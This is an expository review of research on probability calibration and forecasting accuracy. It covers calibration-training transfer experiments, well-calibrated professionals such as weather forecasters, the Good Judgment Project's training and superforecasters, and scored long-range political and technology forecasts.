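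Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999) addressed that point in a larger experiment, reported in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*. They were interested in eyewitnesses, whose confidence sways juries much more than it should. They showed 96 students a film clip of just over three minutes and gave them a general-knowledge quiz. Two days later, the students answered 50 questions about the film and stated their confidence in each answer.

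The training was a short message on the first page of the film questionnaire. Some students read that they had been overconfident on the quiz, others read that most people tend to be overconfident, and the rest read nothing about confidence. Bornstein and Zickafoose matched the students in threes by their calibration on the quiz, then randomly assigned the members of each three to the three groups, so the comparison between groups is cleaner than in Adelaide.

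| | Either message | No message |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 56% | 69% |
| Overconfidence | 6 points | 17 points |

A lesson of one or two sentences about a quiz carried over to memories of a film. The personal message seemed to work better than the general one, leaving overconfidence of 2 points instead of 10, although chance could account for that difference. The general message also seemed to help, even though it contained no information about the student and Perceptronics had concluded from a review of earlier attempts that such warnings do nothing.

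The students' memories were no more accurate, as one would expect, and neither their calibration scores nor their discrimination improved. An experiment of this size could easily miss an improvement in calibration, however. If the messages lowered confidence in every answer by the same amount, reducing overconfidence from 17 points to 6 would improve the miscalibration score by only about 0.025 (0.17² − 0.06²), and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.08. The lack of any gain in discrimination is more informative, and suggests that the students carried over only a shift in confidence.

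A confidence shift may be the easiest part of training to carry over, because it requires no knowledge of the new subject. It suited these students, who were overconfident about both the quiz and the film.

### Generic training and college football

Quizzes and film clips have answers that already exist, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested whether generic training in an app helps people predict future events. In their study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Students who took the more challenging version of the training, which lasted under half an hour, were modestly less overconfident and better calibrated than comparable students, and had better Brier scores.

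In a 1992 experiment by Benson and Önkal, which Stone and Opel summarise, feedback on people's own football forecasts improved their calibration, mainly by making them less overconfident. That feedback did not improve their discrimination, and neither did feedback specifically about discrimination. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' students had practised on generic material instead, so any effect of the app had to carry over both to a new subject and from facts to future events.

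Whether the app caused the difference is less certain. The researchers used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into broad categories by known characteristics and compares only those in the same categories. This accounts for the characteristics they measured, but not for others, such as how seriously a student took the tournament. Students who work carefully through a demanding exercise may well also forecast more carefully.

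Martin and Mandel's results are a further reason for caution. In two much larger experiments, they found no gain from automated feedback, even though people practised and were tested on the same kind of question. If training doesn't improve calibration on its own subject, there is no improvement to carry over to another. However, the two apps were different, and the football training may have been better designed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their own results a proof of concept and ask for further tests of how the app produces its effect.

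### Professionals who are calibrated at work

An afternoon of training may be too little. Weather forecasters are the best-known example of professionals who have spent years giving probabilities and seeing the results. Lichtenstein and colleagues report figures from the US Weather Bureau for 1967 and 1968. In one set of more than 16,800 forecasts, the stated chance of rain in the period immediately ahead differed from the actual frequency by only three percentage points on average.

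In 1951, eight weather forecasters in Salt Lake City gave chances of rain that were too high across most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they were hedging, because the public forgives a false forecast of rain more readily than unexpected rain. Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who split the Brier score into its parts, credited forecasters' later improvement to years of experience with probabilities. He also pointed out that the Weather Bureau's figures came from forecasters' routine work, while some of the earlier, poorer figures came from experiments or from events for which forecasters did not usually give probabilities.

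His second point suggests that the skill is partly specific to the task. In Hartford, Connecticut, forecasters' calibration depended on what counted as rain. Their six-hour forecasts were too high if a trace of less than a hundredth of an inch did not count, but very well calibrated if it did. Their 12-hour forecasts were too low if a trace counted, but very well calibrated if it did not. In another study, two forecasters estimated the next day's high temperature and gave the chance that the true figure would fall within a few degrees of it. Their probabilities were too high at every level they used. But 12,635 forecasts from the 1950s, which covered wind, cloud, visibility and thunderstorms as well as rain, were fairly well calibrated. Weather forecasters can apparently extend their skill to related quantities, but not reliably.

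Results from bridge are similar. Before play starts, the two sides bid to set the contract, the number of tricks that one side undertakes to win. In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren asked players for the probability that the contract would succeed. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. Stone and Opel list Keren's experts and the weather forecasters as exceptions to the generally poor record of professional judgment.

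But expertise in bridge doesn't seem to extend to every prediction about the game. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their own results before each session and learned afterwards how they had done. They knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, but they still predicted better results than they got. These were different players from Keren's, so the contrast could reflect a difference in skill, or people may judge a hand of cards more objectively than their own prospects.

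In other professions, experience has helped less. In a 1962 study by Stuart Oskamp, 21 experienced clinical psychologists read hospital patients' personality-test results and judged whether each patient had been admitted for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. The psychologists were generally overconfident, as were trainees and students, though the students were worse. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe attribute such differences to what they call learnability, since experts often give poor probabilities in fields that lack relevant past data or feedback on outcomes. A rain forecaster has plenty of both, so on this account her calibration comes from her working conditions as much as from her, and she would not take those conditions with her to a new subject.

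### The same people in two subjects

Records from one job can't show how well calibrated a person would be outside it. Lichtenstein and colleagues report limited evidence from 40 members of the armed forces studying at the US Defense Intelligence School. They were heavily overconfident on general-knowledge questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation. Their results closely resembled those of 19 employees of a research institute and a group of British undergraduates. The quiz showed no sign that military work had improved their calibration, but nobody had measured their calibration at work.

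Bornstein and Zickafoose measured the same people's overconfidence in two subjects, though the people were students, not professionals. In their first experiment, two strangers addressed a class, and 117 students later answered 46 questions about what they had seen and 46 about general knowledge. On average, the students were overconfident by 16 points on general knowledge and 19 points on what they had seen. The second experiment, with the film, allowed the same comparison.

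| Correlation between quiz and eyewitness questions | First experiment (117) | Second experiment (96) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Share of answers right | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Overconfidence | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Miscalibration | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Discrimination | 0.16 | 0.24 |

People who stated high confidence on one subject tended to do so on the other, whether or not they knew much about it. Their level of confidence carried over more than their accuracy did. People who could tell their right answers from their wrong ones on the quiz also had a weak tendency to do so as witnesses. A habit of choosing high or low numbers can't explain this.

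Bornstein and Zickafoose suggest that courts could quiz witnesses to find out who tends to be overconfident, though they concede that the quiz would be an imperfect guide. The two correlations for overconfidence account for only about 12% and 3% of the variation between people. Tests of 46 or 50 questions are noisy, so the true links are probably somewhat stronger. The Canadian intelligence analysts erred in opposite directions on two kinds of question about city populations, which shows that even the direction of error can change within one subject.

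A forecaster's calibration on one subject is therefore only weak evidence of her calibration on another, so her scores on unrelated questions are a poor guide to how far to trust her forecasts about AI. When the benefits of calibration training have carried over to another subject at all, they have usually been modest, and discrimination did not improve where researchers also measured it.

The table gives the share of the gain that carried over only for the petroleum experiment, because calculating a share requires the same measure on both subjects. The other entries describe the change on the new task.

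| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Design | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Adams | Dots, general statements, weights | Word pairs | 8 trained, 8 untrained | Better calibration than the untrained group |
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff | General knowledge, two options | Related probability tasks | Trainees tested on other tasks | Modest gains on several tasks, none on two |
| Bornstein and Zickafoose | Short message about overconfidence on a quiz | Memory of a film clip | 96 students, random assignment within matched threes | Overconfidence of 6 points instead of 17; no gain in discrimination |
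| Babadimas and colleagues | General-knowledge ranges | Petroleum ranges | 25 trained, 29 untrained | About half of the gain by before-and-after comparison; none compared with the untrained group |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Generic exercises in an app | College football forecasts | 153 students, matched comparison | Modest gains in calibration and Brier score |

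## Training and selection in geopolitical forecasting tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, US intelligence agencies funded a far larger test of forecast training than the college football study, with random assignment and thousands of volunteers predicting world events. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the agencies had stated with high confidence that the country had weapons of mass destruction, which it did not. They responded to this error in part by creating a research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). Its forecasting programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), was meant to find better ways to collect, weight and combine the judgments of many analysts.

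Five university-based teams competed, each with its own website and volunteers. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), all five worked on the same questions. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project. According to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the competition tested opposing views on whether anything could make people's political forecasts more accurate. After two years the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams. IARPA (2017) later released the project's data, which include millions of forecasts.

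### The volunteers, the questions and the scores

The project recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that 2,246 people started the first year. Their average age was 36, 83% were men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Those who answered enough questions got $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy.

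Each year brought 100 to 150 new questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012 or whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed the 344 questions that had resolved by the end of the third year. These stayed open for 1 to 549 days, with an average of 114. IARPA chose questions that had clear answers, would generally resolve within a year and were hard to predict. It considered a question too easy if the event seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely.

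The project used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, and scored forecasts for every day that a question was open. A forecast stood until the forecaster changed it. Suppose someone gives an event a 60% chance, raises this to 90% halfway through a 100-day question, and the event happens. Her daily score is 0.32 for the first 50 days and 0.02 for the rest, so she averages 0.17. If she had left her forecast at 60%, she would have averaged 0.32. The tournament therefore rewarded people for keeping up with the news as well as for good judgment at the start.

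Volunteers chose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question. Volunteers saw their own scores and a leaderboard, and both changed whenever a question closed.

### CHAMPS KNOW

At the start of each year, some volunteers took an online training module that lasted less than an hour. The module had two versions in the first year. Scenario training taught people to imagine several possible futures, question their assumptions and draw decision trees. Probability training taught five principles under the acronym CHAMP. The project later merged and expanded the material, and by the third year the acronym was CHAMPS KNOW. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) lists its ten principles.

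| Letter | Principle | Advice to the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes | Start from how often similar events have happened |
| H | Hunt for the right information | Look for evidence that bears on the question |
| A | Adjust and update | Change the forecast as far as new evidence justifies |
| M | Mathematical and statistical models | Use them where they exist, knowing their limits |
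| P | Post-mortem analysis | Go back over forecasts once the outcome is known |
| S | Select the right questions | Answer those where you have an advantage; in year four, decide how much effort each one deserves |
| K | Know the power players | Work out who matters and what they want |
| N | Norms and protocols | Learn how the institutions involved work |
| O | Other perspectives | Seek out other political views |
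| W | Wildcards | Allow for accidents and surprises |

The question of whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction illustrates the first principle. Chang and colleagues count eight countries out of 194 that had, or probably had, nuclear weapons at the time of the invasion, a base rate of about 4%. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the rate to about 13%, and counting only the Middle East raises it to about 17%. An analyst could still have good reasons to give a much higher estimate, but she would have to ask whether her evidence justified moving so far from 17%. Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had considered the base rate.

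Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, give an example that fits the N. One question asked whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Someone who had read that most members were in favour but didn't know the institution might expect recognition within weeks, unaware of the many ways the Security Council's permanent members can delay a vote.

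In the first year, the A stood for averaging, which means combining several estimates from polls, models, experts or a forecaster's own repeated guesses. The course kept teaching averaging after the A changed meaning.

Calibration was a small part of the course. Trainees learned how calibration differs from discrimination and why both overconfidence and excessive caution worsen a Brier score. They also took a short knowledge test with feedback, like those in quiz-based courses. Most of the other advice was about judging what was likely to happen, so it could improve discrimination too.

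### The effect of the training

Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained volunteers in each of the four years. The project had assigned them to groups at random, and those who returned usually stayed in the same group.

| Year | Untrained (people) | Trained (people) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 1, scenario training | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
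| 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

Chang and colleagues summarise the gain as 6 to 11%, although they report 12% for the second year. For a rough sense of the gain's size, a forecaster who always says 50% on two-outcome questions would score 0.50 on this scale. In the first year, untrained volunteers beat that score by 0.08 and trained volunteers beat it by 0.12.

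Trained people were more accurate than untrained people both at the beginning of each year and at the end, months after taking the module. Extra effort doesn't seem to explain this. In the fourth year, the trained group spent 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and the untrained group spent 4.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Chang and colleagues left out anyone who answered 30 or fewer questions in a year, so the groups no longer exactly matched the original random assignment. After the first year, the gain among newcomers alone was between 3% and 10% and never quite reached statistical significance, though these groups were small. But Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that some of the "untrained" people in the second year had taken scenario training the year before, which would make the module look less effective than it was.

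### Better calibration or better discrimination

In the quiz experiments, feedback mostly lowered people's confidence and left their discrimination unchanged. Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported that the tournament module improved both calibration and discrimination in the first two years. The statistical evidence was much stronger for discrimination than for calibration, where the effect was only just significant.

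Moore and colleagues measured overconfidence over three years. They defined a person's confidence as the probability she gave to the outcome she thought most likely, and compared it with how often those outcomes occurred.

| | Confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
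| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training cut the overconfidence of people who worked alone from 4.3 points to 2.0. More than half of that drop came from lower confidence and the rest from being right more often. The lower confidence was probably a minor part of the benefit. If people had been overconfident by the same amount on every forecast, the whole drop would have improved the Brier score by only about 0.003 on the tournament's scale, while the trained groups' scores were better by 0.02 to 0.05. Reducing errors at particular levels of confidence, such as 100%, may account for somewhat more of the improvement.

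Moore and colleagues mention that scenario training had no effect on calibration or overconfidence, but in Chang and colleagues' figures it improved scores as much as probability training did. So its benefit presumably came from better discrimination.

In *How does training reduce miscalibration?*, Karimi Motahhar and Gruca later reanalyzed only people's first forecasts on each question in the first year. They compared 137 people who had taken probability training with 170 who had taken none. Training seemed to make people less likely to give probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, though the evidence for this was marginal. It had no clear effect on a general tendency to set probabilities too high.

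Nobody knows which parts of the module improved accuracy. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts were most accurate when the explanation cited comparison classes and less accurate when it cited other political perspectives. The remaining three political principles, as a group, were not associated with accuracy. But forecasters chose when to use each principle. They may have cited comparison classes mostly on questions where good comparisons were easy to find, and those questions may also have been easier to forecast. Forecasts whose explanations cited post-mortems had the worst scores, probably because people hold post-mortems after they have been badly wrong.

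### Confidence and accuracy over time

Moore and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy rose together during the tournament, unlike in Oskamp's 1965 study, where more information made people more confident but not more accurate. In the first month, people were 59.0% confident on average and right 57.0% of the time. In the last month of the third year, they were 76.4% confident and right 76.1% of the time. The questions had changed in between, but confidence and accuracy also rose together within individual questions as the closing date approached, and confidence stayed slightly higher.

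Some of this information was the passing of time. If forecasters are predicting whether a leader will fall by the end of the year and he is still in office in mid-December, that outcome has become less likely even without any news. A forecaster who takes the date into account can become both more confident and more accurate without learning anything about the country.

The largest errors came from forecasts made with certainty. Forecasts that gave an outcome a 100% chance made up 7.8% of the total and came true only 84% of the time, while forecasts at 95% came true 90% of the time. In the first fifth of the time a question was open, forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

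Volunteers could tell when their forecasts on a question were improving, but not which subjects they were good at. They rated their own expertise on every question they answered, and these ratings had little connection with accuracy or calibration. Moore and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to compare what they know now with what they knew last month than to compare themselves with others.

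### Practice and ability

The tournament is much less informative about practice with feedback, because every forecaster received it. Untrained volunteers who worked alone were overconfident by only 4.3 points, compared with about 9 in earlier research, most of it in laboratories. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular scores helped. But the volunteers were well calibrated from the start, before they could have learned much from their scores. They were also unusually educated and motivated, and the website made them assign a probability to every possible outcome, which is known to reduce overconfidence.

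Experience alone seems to have added little. In the second year, untrained returning volunteers and untrained newcomers both scored 0.39. In the third year, the returning volunteers did slightly worse, at 0.36 compared with 0.33 for newcomers. The project had by then moved its best performers into separate teams, but it moved so few that this would have made the remaining volunteers' average only slightly worse. Moore and colleagues also found that people with one, two and three years of experience were about equally well calibrated. They report in their results that calibration improved within a year, but in their discussion they report no improvement.

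Chang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that practice improves accuracy. They measured practice by how many forecasts a person made on each question, and people who made more had better scores in all four years, even after allowing for training and ability. But making more forecasts on a question also means updating more often. In the 100-day example, the second forecast nearly halved the score because it used newer information, which could happen without any gain in skill. People who update often are probably also more interested and follow the news more closely. The result is good evidence that diligent forecasters are more accurate, but it doesn't show that repetition makes people better at forecasting.

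Training also led people to update their forecasts more, at least in some years, and this accounts for part of its effect on accuracy. More updating can't account for the whole effect, because Mellers and colleagues (2014) controlled for how often and how early people forecast and found that trained people were still more accurate.

Ability contributed separately to accuracy. Its most consistent predictors were numeracy and cognitive reflection, which is tested with problems whose obvious answer is wrong. After the first year, high and low scorers on these tests benefited about equally from training. Mellers and colleagues (2015) studied 743 of the volunteers and found that political knowledge and open-mindedness also predicted accuracy, though Chang and colleagues found that open-mindedness did not reliably do so. In Chang and colleagues' analysis, training, updating, ability and motivation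 together explained only 10 to 20% of the differences in accuracy between people.

### How people became superforecasters

At the end of the first year, the project took the five most accurate people from each of its 12 experimental groups, about the top 2% of participants. It named these 60 people superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12, where they could share information and criticise each other's reasoning. It selected new top performers in the same way in later years.

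The top 2% of forecasters will tend to do worse the next time, because some of them were lucky (regression to the mean). AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which draws on Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, gives a correlation of 0.65 between people's performance in one year and the next. So someone who was two standard deviations better than average in one year would, on average, be 1.3 better the next, keeping about two thirds of the advantage.

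The superforecasters did better than that. As a group, they did not fall back towards the average in the second year, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports no such fall in either of two consecutive years. The table gives average second-year Brier scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
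|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, training improved the scores of people who worked alone by 0.04, while superforecasters beat trained members of ordinary teams by 0.15. The superforecasters were better calibrated, but much of their advantage came from discrimination.

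The superforecasters' advantage cannot all be attributed to talent that the project had discovered. Selection also gave them a title, excellent teammates and, it seems, a great deal of motivation. In the second year, they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question and answered 95 questions, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6 and answered 61. Working in a team improved accuracy even for randomly assigned volunteers. Leaving half of the 60 superforecasters in ordinary teams would have shown how much their new surroundings contributed, but the project was also trying to win a competition and promoted all of them.

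The group average also does not show turnover among superforecasters. According to AI Impacts, about 70% kept their status from one year to the next. The correlation of 0.65 is a better guide to how much of a person's advantage lasts under ordinary conditions, because it covers all the forecasters. It may understate how much skill persists, because some volunteers will have lost interest or become busier between years.

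The project's victory is poor evidence for the effect of training alone. Trained volunteers, teams and superforecasters all contributed to its official forecasts. The project combined many people's judgments, gave more weight to those with better records, and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%.

### New questions on the same kind of task

The tournaments are much better evidence of transfer than the quiz experiments in one respect, because the module improved forecasts of events that had not happened when people took it. The questions changed every year and ranged from elections and wars to oil prices. Mellers and colleagues (2015) sorted the questions by region, format and length, and found that people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others.

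But this was fairly near transfer. The project wrote the module to win a tournament of this type, and four of its ten principles are about politics. The others, such as starting from a base rate, could apply to almost any subject, but nobody tested them outside world affairs, and Chang and colleagues don't establish which kinds of question benefit most. No group took only the knowledge test with feedback, so the results don't show that a calibration quiz alone improves forecasts of world events.

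The horizons were also short, with most questions closing within months, and the scores in the table improved greatly as closing approached. Untrained people working alone went from 0.46 in the first week to 0.26 in the last, five times the gain from training in the first week. AI Impacts warns that the project's results may not extend to technological progress or to events further in the future, but adds that the methods are not specific to politics or the near term.

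Feedback was also unusually good. A volunteer who answered 65 questions in a year saw a new result every few days on average, and IARPA had made sure that each question would have a clear answer. The tournament also avoided events that seemed very likely or very unlikely, so its results are little evidence of whether people can tell a 1% chance from a 5% one. Volunteers could skip questions they knew little about, and the module encouraged them to do so in its third year.

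One question from the first year shows how much the results depend on having many forecasts. It asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea between September and December 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered the figure as quiet weeks went by, as the module advises. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The better method can easily score worse on a single question, but over hundreds of questions such surprises average out and it scores better.

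## Long horizons and scarce feedback

Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead, but a few questions stayed open for more than a year. In his review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from the project's unpublished fourth-year report that shows how accuracy varied with the time left before a question closed. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at telling which events would happen. Superforecasters were much better than chance, and did about as well at 375 days as at 125.

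Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling fairly slowly as horizons lengthen, though nobody can tell from the chart whether it does. The few questions that stayed open that long may also have been unusual.

### Experts one to five years ahead

Tetlock had already asked about more distant events in the project behind his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked each expert about four countries, two inside the expert's speciality and two outside it, with an average of about 17 features per country. For most questions, the expert gave a probability for each of three possible futures, such as economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

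The horizons ran from one year to 25, but few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock wrote the book. His "long-term" results therefore mostly cover three to five years. Muehlhauser quotes these scores:

| | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 0.020 | 0.021 |

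Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of these experts "declined toward chance five years out". Their scores worsened less with the longer horizon than Muehlhauser had expected. The experts' probabilities were off by about 15 points at the shorter horizon and 16 at the longer one, and their discrimination fell by about a fifth.

But they had little skill to lose, because their discrimination exceeded their miscalibration by only 0.004 at one to two years and fell short of it by 0.005 at the longer horizon. At that longer horizon, stating the base rate every time would have scored slightly better, though the comparison is a little unfair because nobody knew the base rates in advance. Still, miscalibration cancelled out nearly all the benefit of their discrimination, so better calibration would have helped them a great deal.

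### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The last of the project's 25-year forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They chose these subjects because both change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well.

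Thirteen people made nuclear forecasts in 1988 and 34 did so in 1997. Both times, they gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. Fifteen people counted as nuclear experts and nine as border experts, based on how they described their own careers.

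India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, along with the scores of a comparison forecast that always equals the true base rate for that horizon.

| Subject and horizon | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
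| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear experts' score was half that of the base-rate forecast. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare weapons and 9% to the others, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, where errors grew about two and a half times as fast as in forecasts about nuclear weapons.

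The nuclear experts' advantage came almost entirely from discrimination, which was 0.046 for them and 0.023 for non-experts. Miscalibration was tiny in both groups, at 0.002 for experts and 0.003 for non-experts. Perfect calibration would have improved the non-experts' average score only from 0.057 to 0.054, which is still worse than the experts' 0.034.

Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the experts got most of this advantage from asking a few good questions: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions or military strikes could stop it. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea first tested a bomb nine years later. Knowledge of borders may be less useful because political scientists understand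 the causes of secession less well than engineers understand the requirements for a bomb.

The result is encouraging but rests on very few events. Pakistan's tests account for five of the ten positive outcomes in the nuclear data, because they settled questions from both years and at several horizons. The main statistical test treats all 126 combinations of candidate, year and horizon as separate cases, so it makes the experts' lead look more certain than it is. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero.

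Forecasting over long horizons also requires arithmetic that a quiz doesn't teach. If an event has a constant 20% risk of happening in any five-year period, the risk is 1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later probabilities by less than this formula implies. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula. A trainer could teach it in a few minutes, although real risks don't always stay constant.

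### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

Muehlhauser looked for other collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that he could learn little from them, partly because of vague wording. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without specifying whether a program that could beat people at chess would count. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to check.

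Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers checking it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Past forecasters also rarely stated how sure they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. Their forecasts usually have no simple baseline for comparison, such as a continuation of the existing trend, so a forecaster could look good by predicting only easy things. Many probably had little reason to worry about accuracy, because nobody planned to check.

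One remedy for vague wording is to appoint judges in advance. A Metaculus question asked whether either of two groups of inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. It named two people to decide and three physicists to settle any disagreement. But forecasters then have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the physics.

### Scored collections of technology forecasts

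In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half were good and timely predictions. In computing and communications, about 80% were.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) examined nine characteristics of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate at shorter horizons and when forecasters used quantitative methods. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than others, but the data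 did not explain why.

Muehlhauser then commissioned one of the same researchers to study longer horizons. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) scored 423 forecasts from government reports, think tanks and similar sources, covering population, the economy and energy as well as technology. A forecast counted as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. For example, a ten-year forecast made in 1990 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

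| Forecasts | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years ahead | 47 | 34% |
| 11–20 years ahead | 124 | 34% |
| More than 20 years ahead | 252 | 37% |
| From quantitative trends | 78 | 49% |
| From expert opinion | 58 | 17% |

Mullins estimates that random guessing would have succeeded 21% of the time, and she found no significant difference between horizons. But the method allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast counts as a success if it misses by up to three years in either direction, and a 30-year forecast if it misses by up to nine.

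If an event could fall anywhere in a 59-year span, as Mullins assumed, a random date would succeed about 12% of the time for a ten-year forecast and between 23% and 38% of the time for forecasts of 21 to 36 years. The ten-year forecasts therefore beat guessing easily, but the longest ones may barely have beaten it. Accuracy probably did decline at longer horizons, as Fye and colleagues found.

The results for experts are weaker evidence than they look. Mullins concludes that every method beat guessing, but her test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and the experts' 17% is below the 21% for guesses. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the research organisation RAND. One forecast was that the military would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected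 they were misreading such forecasts.

Muehlhauser is sceptical of the study's scoring method because it treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen. For example, a 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in work in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the forecast was scored as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. He advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

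### Experts and models on the cost of energy

Energy costs avoid many of these problems because people can measure them and compare them with ranges that experts stated in advance. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared how well experts and simple statistical models had forecast the 2019 costs of six energy technologies.

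Some of the models used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The others used Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Meng and colleagues generated the model forecasts from various starting years in the past, so they were not simply fitting a line to known costs.

The models' ranges contained the true cost more often than the experts' did, and the models' middle estimates were closer to it. But both underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did.

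So the experts' ranges were often too narrow to contain the true cost, and their middle estimates were too high. If an expert predicts a cost between $80 and $120 and the true cost turns out to be $60, calibration training might teach her to widen her range to $50 to $150, which would contain the true cost. But the range would still be centred on $100, so anyone using it to plan solar farms would still overestimate the cost.

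The forecasts looked no more than ten years ahead. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, also warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the forecasts covered one particular period and technologies whose costs tend to move together. Six technologies that beat expectations for a shared reason are weaker evidence than six independent cases. But *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many recent projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

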